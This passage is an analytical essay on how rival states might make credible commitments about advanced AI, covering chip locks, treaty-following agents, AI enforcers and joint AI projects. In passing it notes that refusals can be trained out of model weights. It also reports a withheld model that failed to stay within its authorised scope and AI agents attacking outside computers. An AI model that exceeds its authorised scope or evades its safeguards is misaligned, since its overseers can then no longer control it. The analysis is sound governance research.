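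Mazarr points out that peace in the Cold War rested on each side's ability to retaliate after an attack, whereas MAIM relies on each side's readiness to attack first. Like Frelinger and Mueller, he would rather make AI industries harder to sabotage. Protecting its own systems helps a rival that is falling behind keep the power to retaliate, but better protection for the leader's data centres takes away one of the few ways the rival could enforce a deal. A leader that fortifies its data centres therefore needs to offer the rival some other protection, preferably before the work is finished.

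## Technical locks and AI systems as enforcers

A leader could also protect its rival with a foreclosure guarantee, giving up its own ability to dominate so that nobody would have to punish it later. Unlike a penalty, a lock that works doesn't have to grow with the temptation to dominate, and it survives a change of government because it doesn't depend on what the new leaders want. But the more the leader could gain by dominating, the more reason it has to break the lock.

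An imperfect lock can still save the bargain. In the worked example, which uses illustrative figures, a lock that holds the rising side's chance of winning to 0.5 can have up to a 37% chance of failing, the same maximum as for an agreed limit. This maximum falls to 22% if failure would make the rising side certain to win, and to 15% if that side would also suffer no losses.

### Rules inside the model

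A model specification is a developer's document setting out how an AI system should behave. *Demonstrating Restraint* suggests adding a rule to respect other countries' sovereignty, which the United States has already promised to do in the UN Charter and in its Shanghai Communiqué with China. Developers would train their models to follow the rule and refuse to help destroy another state. Patell and Guest would also require a public process for changing the specification, audits whenever someone removed the rule, and tight limits on who could use a model without it.

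The government may be able to get hold of the model and remove the rule. Anyone who has a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, can cheaply train its refusals away. Even users without the weights often trick models into breaking their rules. To rely on the rule, China would have to know how the Americans had trained the model and that nobody had altered it since. Without that knowledge, the rule is only a signal, and a weak one by Kydd's standard, because an aggressive government gives up little by accepting a rule it can delete.

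Developers could instead try to build models that lack the dangerous skills. This is difficult because a model may acquire those skills as it becomes more capable overall, and developers would then have to find and remove them.

### Chips that enforce limits

Hardware is harder to alter than a model's training. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes AI chips that carry a second processor to check how they are used, inside a tamper-resistant enclosure. In the strictest version, the chips would not run any computation that broke agreed rules, such as a training run above a certain size. Changing the rules would require cryptographic signatures from all or most of the participating governments, so no government could do it alone. A country with its own chip factories could still leave by making ordinary chips, but this would take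 time and give the others a chance to react.

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of promise that such chips could support. A balance-of-power guarantee stops any state from getting too far ahead. A sovereignty guarantee lets the leader pull ahead but forbids it to threaten other states' survival, for instance by undermining their nuclear deterrents. The leader would much prefer a sovereignty guarantee, since that lets it keep most of the benefits of its lead. The follower has good reason to refuse one, because it would have to sign before anyone knew which inventions might threaten its deterrent, and once they appeared it could be too weak to demand new rules.

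One balance-of-power guarantee would give each bloc the means to disable much of the other's AI computing power. Aarne and Petrie compare this to the sabotage threat proposed by Hendrycks and colleagues, except that it would involve no explosions. A lagging state could still punish the leader after the leader had pulled ahead, as long as the leader depended on chips that the lagging state could disable.

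Neither bloc is likely to trust a chip the other designed. Some people suspect the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two American encryption standards, and a flaw in a physical enclosure could be even harder to spot. Each device could therefore contain two processors, one from each bloc, and shut down if their outputs differed.

The greatest weakness is that a single compromised device might be enough to extract a powerful model and run it on unregulated chips. Aarne and Petrie suggest that inspectors thoroughly test about one finished device in 1,000. At that rate, if someone slipped 1,000 compromised devices into production, the inspectors would have a 63% chance of catching at least one. If there were only ten, the chance would be 1%.

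A state might also discover a flaw that unlocks a huge number of chips, then refuse to sign the update that would fix it. That state could then be the only one not bound by the rules, and the lock would have caused the shift in power it was supposed to prevent.

### Weapons that fire only in defence

In 1987 Eric Drexler proposed "active shields", weapons with built-in limits on offensive use. Sensors and software would keep the weapon locked unless they detected an attack under way. Patell and Guest also consider a simpler limit, a missile that disables itself if it enters a particular country's airspace. Nuclear weapons already have locks that prevent unauthorised firing, but those locks protect a government from its own personnel, while an active shield would have to restrain the government itself.

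The lock's weakest point is its trigger. The leader could fake an attack on itself to unlock its weapons, while its rival could hide a real attack to keep them locked. Each side would also have an incentive to argue for a trigger it secretly knew how to fool. A lock that depends only on a missile's location would be harder to fool, though someone could still feed it a false position.

Shields would also have to replace much of the leader's arsenal, because otherwise the leader could attack with its other weapons. A purely defensive weapon might even help it do so. A state with a nearly perfect missile defence could launch a first strike with ordinary missiles and survive the retaliation. Partly for this reason, the United States and the Soviet Union limited missile defences by treaty in 1972, though the United States withdrew in 2002. Restricting defensive weapons may therefore reassure a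 nuclear-armed rival more than building them.

### Automatic penalties

Automatic degradation works in the opposite way to an active shield. If sensors detected a first strike by the leader, the system would lock or destroy some of the leader's own assets, perhaps by cutting power to its military data centres. Patell and Guest class this as a punishment because the leader could still attack.

Automatic enforcement would remove the risk that a human guarantor hesitates to punish a powerful state. In the worked example, a guarantor that punished 40% of breaches needed a penalty of 3.78 to deter a breach. An automatic system that punished 90% of breaches would need a penalty of only 1.72, even with a 2% chance of punishing a leader that had kept its word.

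The rival could try to trigger the system by forging evidence of an attack. This may be difficult if the system accepts only authenticated messages, but easier if it relies on radar or seismic readings. Governments could include a way to halt the punishment, as the UN snapback did by allowing the Security Council to vote. Without one, a false alarm could be disastrous, but a dominant state might manage to use it to escape punishment. The leader could also avoid most of the penalty by keeping its important assets outside the system.

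### Secret systems, ordinary research and successors

None of these locks would reassure a rival that suspected the leader of hiding an unrestricted AI system. Inspectors can examine a system they know about, but proving that no others exist is much harder. To do that, they would have to account for most of the country's computing power, including any data centres it had not declared.

Even a lock on every AI system might not restrict the use of what those systems invent. A model locked against designing weapons could still help develop better sensors or rockets, which the leader could then use without any AI. A broader lock could stop much of this research, but it would also block useful work in medicine and industry.

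Developers also increasingly use AI systems to build their successors, and each successor would need the same lock. If each generation had a 95% chance of keeping it, the chance that the lock would have failed by the tenth generation would be 40%, just above the example's 37% limit. (This treats a late failure as being as harmful as an early one.)

Patell and Guest consider systems that would refuse to help build any successor without the lock. They point out that this would conflict with another safety measure, since developers want to be able to change an AI system's goals if something goes wrong. Someone could also use the same method to make bad rules permanent.

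### Treaty-following AI

A government that relied on AI agents to run its armed forces and ministries might be unable to break a treaty if the agents refused to help. In *Treaty-Following AI*, Maas and Olasunkanmi (2025) propose agents that obey their government except when an order would violate a chosen treaty. Their proposal adapts the idea of law-following AI, which the Institute for Law & AI's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) traces to an article by Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues.

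Before acting, an AI agent would identify the parts of the treaty that its plan might breach and interpret them. If the text was unclear, it could consult the rulings of a tribunal set up by the treaty. It would then estimate how likely the plan was to breach the treaty and refuse if the risk exceeded an agreed level. A leading state that promised to share its AI wealth could write the payments into such a treaty, and its agents would refuse orders to withhold them.

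The proposal also responds to a way AI could weaken promises between states. Officials sometimes refuse illegal orders or leak them to the press, which makes it harder for a government to break a treaty quietly. AI agents loyal only to the government would be less likely to do either. Maas and Olasunkanmi cite experiments in which machine agents complied with requests to cheat much more often than human agents did.

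AI systems can already write good legal arguments. Researchers anonymously submitted AI-generated written arguments to the 2025 Jessup competition, in which law students argue a fictional international case. Judges gave the arguments average to superior marks, with a few close to perfect, but the arguments were weaker in legal analysis than in organisation. In other experiments, Ashley Deeks and Duncan Hollis found that language models could describe the correct method for identifying customary international law without using it.

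An agent trained to please its users may also interpret a treaty in its government's favour, so two countries' agents could reach opposite conclusions while both claimed to comply. A tribunal could settle some of these disputes. It would help less with large teams of agents, in which each agent might judge its small task lawful even though the whole operation breached the treaty. Maas and Olasunkanmi think today's agents are probably too unreliable for direct use in such a system.

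Treaty-following agents also restrain a government only as far as it depends on them. It could still order human soldiers, or unrestricted agents in a hidden data centre, to break the treaty.

### AI systems that hold the power to punish

A more ambitious proposal would give AI systems control of enough weapons to enforce agreements between rival states. States have created enforcers over themselves, as the American states did when they formed a federal government, but rival great powers have never trusted a world institution with that much force. Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues noted in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) that trusted hardware and automated contracts could let people delegate commitments to machines without a central authority. Advanced AI might go further, because it could in principle apply the same rules indefinitely.

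Two governments might each begin with their own AI systems, which would inspect one another and train a joint successor. The governments would jointly hold the successor's weights and gradually give it more power. Supporters expect leaders to accept this because they would already be relying on AI to run their armies and economies. They also argue that an imperfect enforcer would be good enough if it were better than risking war or defeat.

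In the worked example, such an enforcer would fill the role of the missing court. Suppose it guarantees the declining side 66% of each period's benefits. The declining side would accept up to about a 5.6% chance each period that the rising side takes control of the enforcer, provided the declining side would still get the share that the rising side would rather give up than fight over. If the declining side would get nothing after a takeover, it would accept only about a 2% chance.

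Both governments would have to trust the people who trained the system, the people who maintained its computers and the system itself. The leader's companies would probably know most about how to build it, so the rival would rely on engineers from the country it feared. Each side could instead build its own enforcer and require both to agree before acting. Either system could then block an attack, but the attacker's own system could also block punishment for one.

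A greater ability to make binding commitments could also cause conflict. *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (2026) describes two AI agents that can bind themselves before they negotiate. One might demand everything if it can prove that the other will give in, and otherwise accept no less than half. Conditional commitments like this can help the agents avoid a clash, but the agents can also lock themselves into incompatible demands and end up fighting. In the worked example, the declining side's best possible share is 76% and the rising side's is 44%. If each committed to its best share, their demands would total 120%.

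An enforced settlement would also preserve whatever balance of power existed when the parties made it. If the AI systems were loyal to particular leaders instead of their countries, those leaders could use the settlement to stay in power permanently.

### What the withheld model suggests

OpenAI shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026, according to The Wall Street Journal. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope.

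Staying within an authorised scope is simpler than following a treaty. OpenAI could set the limits itself, had full access to the model, and controlled its training. An AI enforcer would have to apply rules negotiated by rivals while governments with much to gain tried to subvert it. If a leading laboratory could not keep its own model within bounds, neither government has much reason yet to trust an AI system with weapons.

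The decision is a mildly encouraging sign for testing, since OpenAI found the problem before releasing the model. But OpenAI's agents had attacked outside computers earlier in the year, and Beijing could not have checked the internal tests itself. The failure involved a general-purpose model, and a narrower system that only looked for treaty breaches might be more reliable. Such a system could also report to human officials instead of controlling weapons.

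### Locks that arrive before power shifts

A rival that fears being overtaken needs a guarantee before the leader becomes dominant, but an AI system capable of enforcing one may not exist until afterwards. The leader would probably have such a system first. The leader's promise to hand over power to the system later would be as hard to believe as any other promise by a rising state.

Chip locks may also arrive late. Patell and Guest cite an estimate by Petrie and colleagues that the technology could take "several years" to develop. Aarne and Petrie expect an international body could agree sooner on an interim standard based on existing security hardware, though it would be less secure. Governments would also have to track or replace the chips already installed. If a country's computing power doubled every year, those chips would still make up an eighth of the total after three years.

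A late lock can still help if power shifts gradually. Suppose the rising side's chance of winning climbs from 0.3 to 0.8 in three equal steps, which is too fast for a bargain in the worked example. A lock that stopped the climb after two steps, at about 0.63, would make a bargain possible, even if the declining side saw only a 47% chance that the lock would be ready by then. If the whole rise came in one step, the lock would have to be ready before that step.

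The rising side has a reason to delay work on the lock, because every advance it makes before the lock is ready improves its position. Its rival should help develop and test the lock from the start, so it can notice any delay while it still has the power to respond.

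## Shared control of the leading AI project

A leading state could let its rival help run the project that builds its AI systems, instead of promising to use those systems well. This is more credible than a promise of later benefits, provided the rival keeps enough control to defend its share after power has shifted.

### Why a vote can be worth more than a payment

Acemoglu and Robinson (2000) used similar reasoning in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* to explain why 19th-century elites gave poorer citizens the vote. In their model, a rich elite rules a poor majority that can threaten revolution only in some periods. When the threat appears, the elite can tax itself and give the money to the poor, but it will stop once the threat passes. If it gives the poor the vote instead, they can set taxes themselves in every period.

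Suppose the transfer is worth 1 in each period, discounted as in the worked example, and the threat returns in one period out of five. The poor would value the elite's payments at 2.8 and the vote at 10. If they expected to gain 5 from a revolution, the vote would prevent one but the payments would not. A more frequent threat makes the payments more believable, because the elite has to keep making them. A rival about to be overtaken can threaten the leader only for a while, so it has more need of a vote than a rival whose nuclear weapons will always protect it.

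Britain extended the vote in 1832, 1867 and 1884, and taxes rose from about 8% of national product in 1867 to 19% in 1927. Acemoglu and Robinson accept that changing values, rivalry within the elite and middle-class pressure probably contributed, but consider the threat of revolution the main reason for the reforms. Acemoglu and Robinson (2018) later corrected the paper's proposition about when the elite pays and when it extends the vote, so the exact conditions are less secure than the general argument.

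The argument depends on the elite being unable to take the vote back, which was never certain. *Theory of Political Transitions* mentions many Latin American coups aimed at reducing redistribution. In the franchise model, giving the vote to some of the poor also has "no commitment value" if they are too few to form a majority. A rival with 30% of the votes in a joint AI project would be in the same position as those voters if a simple majority decided everything.

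Giving a rival votes in an AI project is a less credible commitment than extending the vote to the poor. The poor were still numerous after they got the vote, which helped them defend it, whereas the leader expects to leave its rival far behind. Unless the rival also controls something the project needs, such as chips or encryption keys, its vote would depend on a promise the leader could later break.

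### Power-sharing after civil wars

*Institutionalizing Peace* (Hartzell and Hoddie 2003) examines 38 civil wars that ended through negotiation between 1945 and 1998. The former enemies could share or divide power in four areas: central government, territory, the armed forces and the economy. The more of these areas an agreement covered, the more likely the peace was to last.

*Managing Conflict after Civil War* (Hoddie 2014) suggests that several kinds of power-sharing protect a group better than one, because the others remain if one fails. Agreeing to share power is also a costly signal, since leaders give up hope of total victory and risk being accused of betraying their own side.

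Parties to civil war settlements often fail to carry out their promises about the armed forces, the area most like a joint AI project. *Civil War Settlements and the Implementation of Military Power-Sharing Arrangements* (Hoddie and Hartzell, 2003) examined 16 agreements between 1980 and 1996 that promised to share or divide military power, and found that the parties fully carried out that promise in only half. Peace was more likely to last when they did, but enemies who already trusted each other more may have been both readier to combine their armies and more likely to keep the peace.

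Other researchers dispute the general finding. *Power Sharing, Protection, and Peace* (Gates, Graham and colleagues, 2016) found that only institutions that constrain governments, such as independent courts and guaranteed civil liberties, made civil war less likely. The United States and China have no independent court above them. Results also depend on what researchers count as power-sharing. *Power-Sharing and Peace-Building* (Sambanis, 2020) compares two studies of roughly the same period, one counting nine cases and the other more than 30.

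Sharing power can also create a new commitment problem. In a formal model by Jack Paine, giving the opposition more power helps it defend its share but also helps it overthrow the ruler, who may therefore refuse to share. *Power sharing, conflict resolution, and the logic of pre-emptive defection* argues that rebels, as the weaker side, may also break a deal by returning to war before they disarm, unless the settlement contains specific guarantees against the risks they face. China would have a similar reason to keep its own AI programme until it was sure of its place in a joint one.

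Walter's study of civil wars found that outside guarantees helped. In her later book, *Committing to Peace*, she concluded that the parties need both power-sharing and a third party to enforce or verify disarmament. Generous terms can also provoke people who stand to lose from them. Rwanda's Arusha Accords promised extensive power-sharing between Hutu and Tutsi, but Hutu extremists who opposed power-sharing wrecked the settlement, and the 1994 genocide followed.

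### The Coal and Steel Community

In May 1950, the French foreign minister, Robert Schuman, proposed that France and West Germany put their coal and steel industries, which had armed both sides in two world wars, under a common High Authority. He said the plan, which became the European Coal and Steel Community, would make war between the two countries "not merely unthinkable, but materially impossible". West Germany was the rising power, and France could expect to lose its hold over German industry as the Allied occupation ended.

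The High Authority of the European Coal and Steel Community had nine members, no more than two from any country, who were not supposed to take instructions from their governments. They decided by majority, and a court settled disputes. West Germany had a good reason to join, because the Community replaced an authority that had controlled only the Ruhr's coal and steel, and put French industry under the same rules.

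The mines and steelworks stayed in place under their existing owners, so a German government could still have seized the ones on its territory. A more direct attempt to pool military power failed in 1954, when the French parliament rejected a joint European army, and West Germany began to rearm within NATO the following year. The members also kept final control over their industries. In 1959, when unsold coal was piling up, they refused to give the High Authority emergency powers to limit production.

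France and Germany have never come close to war since, but they also had a common enemy and American protection. The Community is evidence that a rising state will accept shared control if it gets equal treatment, but it is weaker evidence that shared control alone would restrain that state.

### Designing a joint AI project

Two papers from the research organisation Forethought draw on Intelsat, the body that the United States and its allies founded in 1964 to run a global satellite network. *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) takes lessons from its history. *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) turns those lessons into a detailed design with a draft treaty, but states that many of the specifics are surely wrong.

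| Design choice | Intelsat from 1964 | Forethought's 2026 design |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership | Member countries that invested | United States 52%, eight other founders 15% between them, 10% for countries that follow the rules, 23% for new members and investors |
| Ordinary decisions | Majority of weighted votes; United States 60.1% at first and never below 50.5% | Majority of weighted votes; United States 52% |
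| Major decisions | American votes plus 12.5%, or plus 8.5% on some matters after 60 days | Two-thirds of votes and two-thirds of founders |
| Hardware | Members owned their ground stations | Half the chips in the United States and half in other founding countries, with kill switches available to every founder |
| Technology | Members had free access to inventions and data | Founders each hold part of the encrypted model weights, and two-thirds must agree to unlock them |
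| Work outside the project | No separate regional systems | No training run above 10²⁷ calculations without approval |
| Main rival | Left out of the founding talks | China may join, but not as a founder |

The draft treaty leaves out the condition that two-thirds of founders must agree, which makes the voting rules more important. Companies may buy shares but get no votes. If they bought the whole 23% and the count ignored their shares, the United States would have 52 of the remaining 77 votes, just over two-thirds, and could make every major decision alone.

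China would get much less protection than the founders. Even if it bought the whole 23%, it could not block a two-thirds vote alone, and it would have no kill switch or share of the model weights. It would receive profits, but the founders would still control the project. The design leaves Taiwan out of the founding group to make Chinese membership easier, and leaves China out on the assumption that Washington would not accept it as a founder.

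This kind of project could protect America's allies from American dominance but worsen China's position. To get decisively ahead, it would fund training runs perhaps three to ten times larger than would otherwise happen. Outside countries that stopped training the most advanced models would be promised a share of the profits, access to some models and respect for their sovereignty, but the group making these promises would expect to dominate them. Bell, Gluckstein and colleagues, in *Military Power-Sharing and Inclusion in Peace Processes*, found a similar danger after civil wars, where military power-sharing can give groups outside the deal a reason to press their claims violently.

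Forethought acknowledges that leaving China out could lead to racing or conflict. It argues for starting with allies because they are a small group that can agree quickly and already shares sensitive information. The United States kept the Intelsat negotiations away from the United Nations partly because it feared the Soviet Union would delay them.

Governments could also leave development to companies and encourage investors around the world to buy shares in them. This would be easier to arrange, but foreign shareholders would still depend on the host government not to seize the companies.

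### One AI system serving two governments

If two governments shared an AI system, they would have to decide how much weight it gave to each one's interests. They could agree on a fixed split, such as half each, but Critch and Russell (2017) showed in *Servant of Many Masters* that a fixed split can be wasteful when the two disagree about what will happen.

In their example, Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake. Each values half the cake at 20 and the whole cake at 30. Neither cares about the cake's colour, but Alice is 90% sure it will be red and Bob is 90% sure it will be green. If the robot cuts the cake in half, each gets 20. If it gives the whole cake to whoever guessed the colour correctly, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, so both prefer the bet.

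The general result covers a system that makes many decisions as it learns about the world. A policy is efficient if no other policy would make one party better off, by its own beliefs, without making the other worse off. Under an efficient policy, each party's weight at any time is proportional to

starting weight × the probability that party gave to what the system has observed.

The weights stay fixed if the parties have the same beliefs. Otherwise, weight shifts towards the party whose predictions prove more accurate. Suppose Washington and Beijing start with equal weights. Washington thinks the American lead has a 60% chance of growing in each of the next five years, Beijing thinks the chance is 40%, and both treat each year's outcome as independent of the others. If the lead grows every year, Washington ends up with about 88% of the weight.

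A bet like this could help when both governments expect to rise. In the illustrative worked example, two such governments each wanted 57.6% of the benefits, which adds up to more than 100%. They could agree that whichever side rises will get 64% from the next period on. Both can accept this because each expects to be that side. Once power has shifted, the side that rose could get no more than 64% by force and the other no more than 16%, so neither has a reason to break the deal.

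The dangerous time is after one side learns that it has lost the bet but before its power has declined. If it still has a 0.7 chance of winning a conflict, it can lock in 5.6 by fighting, while the contract is worth at most 4.24, so it would rather fight. If its chance is only 0.5, it can lock in only 4 and may keep to the contract.

A bet on something other than power could be even harder to enforce, because the stronger side might lose it. Critch and Russell recognise this problem, saying that such contracts could help negotiations succeed if the parties remain willing to uphold them after the bets are settled.

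A government might also refuse because it is unsure of its own forecasts. In the cake example, betting the whole cake is better than splitting it equally only for someone more than two-thirds sure of the colour. If the parties disagree less than this and start with equal weights, the efficient policy is to cut the cake in half. But small disagreements can add up over many observations, and a government that was wrong for several years could lose nearly all its influence, both for itself and for its successors.

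The theorem also assumes that each party knows the other's real beliefs. Governments have reasons to misstate theirs to get a better bet, and a country that hosts the system might influence what the system observes. The result doesn't determine the starting weights, so the two sides would still have to bargain over them.

### How a joint project could fail

The host country could seize the project. If the United States took over its half of the chips, it would lose access to the other half. That would set it back only about three months, based on the estimate that each doubling of computing power is worth about three months of progress. The other founders would have as many chips as the United States, but they could compete only if they stayed together and had a working copy of the model.

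Kill switches would be a stronger deterrent if they worked, but the host would have physical access to the machines and might disable the switches first. Splitting the encrypted model weights protects them in storage, but to use the model, the project has to decrypt them inside a data centre, which may be in the country most likely to steal them. Forethought's 2025 paper leaves open whether anyone could enforce the rules on a member that gained a decisive strategic advantage.

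Britain's experience in the Manhattan Project suggests that shared knowledge lasts longer than a formal right of consent. In the secret Quebec Agreement of August 1943, the United States and Britain agreed to work together on the atomic bomb and not to use it against others without each other's consent. Congress ended most of that cooperation in 1946 by restricting the sharing of atomic secrets, and Britain gave up its right of consent in 1948. But British scientists had worked at Los Alamos and taken their knowledge home, and Britain tested its own bomb in 1952. One of those scientists, Klaus Fuchs, had also passed secrets to the Soviet Union.

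Intelsat's members began to compete with it in the 1970s, first with domestic satellites and later with regional systems. Members of a joint AI project could likewise leave with what they had learned. If they can easily leave and build their own systems, the host has less chance to exploit them, but the project loses its ability to control the technology. A project that guarded its methods closely would control the technology better but leave its members more dependent on the host.

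A member could also train a powerful model in secret without leaving the project. A training run of 10²⁷ calculations would take 100,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips about ten months at typical efficiency. Forethought's proposal would let the project change its limit as methods improve, but a lower limit would require inspectors to find much smaller data centres.

Disagreement could paralyse the project even if nobody cheated. Hoddie reports that critics of power-sharing after civil wars say it gives each group the means to block decisions and demand more. At Intelsat, some decisions needed fewer votes after 60 days, and members took most decisions unanimously. Decisions about whether to release or pause an AI system would probably be more divisive. If work stopped whenever members disagreed, a member with a secret project could gain by blocking every decision. If work continued despite disagreement,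 whoever ran the data centres would in effect decide.

### Whether sharing removes the shift in power

A joint project that everyone expects to collapse may only postpone the conflict. In the worked example, suppose that the project holds the leader's chance of winning at 0.3 until it collapses, and that the chance then jumps to 0.8. Just before the collapse, the rival faces the same choice as at the start and still does better by acting first.

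A temporary project works better if it lets some power shift while it runs. Suppose the leader's chance rises to 0.5 next period, stays there for three periods and then jumps to 0.8. By the end, the rival can lock in only 4, so it accepts the leader's best credible offer of 4.24. The rival will also join at the start, provided the leader gives it almost all the benefits until the project ends.

Shared control permanently removes the commitment problem if the rival, when it leaves the project, can hold the leader's chance of winning a conflict to about 0.61 or less. To do this, the rival would need its own engineers, chips or surviving nuclear weapons, because a dominant leader could ignore its votes.

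A leader that shares early gives up secrecy, some control over how fast the project moves, and the chance to dictate terms later. That chance is worth most if its lead is growing. If its lead is shrinking, sharing may make its position more dangerous. Suppose China is catching up, and what it learns in a joint project raises its future chance of winning from 0.8 to 0.9. The shortfall in the bargain then grows from 1.36 to 2.08.

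Intelsat shows why a leader might still accept that risk. American negotiators expected their country's technological dominance to fade, so they traded later influence for a quick agreement and control over the first decisions, including the type of satellite. They promised to renegotiate, and a new agreement that took effect in 1973 capped the American vote at 40%. But the United States needed its partners' consent by then, and the stakes were much lower than they would be with AI.

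Forethought points out that the United States may be less willing to make this trade if its dominance in AI is growing. That is when its rival would most need a share of control. Waiting until it is clear which side is gaining power would therefore make agreement harder, but a rival that expects to gain strength may also prefer to wait. Paine finds that an opposition may hold out for a better power-sharing deal later, even though this risks conflict now.
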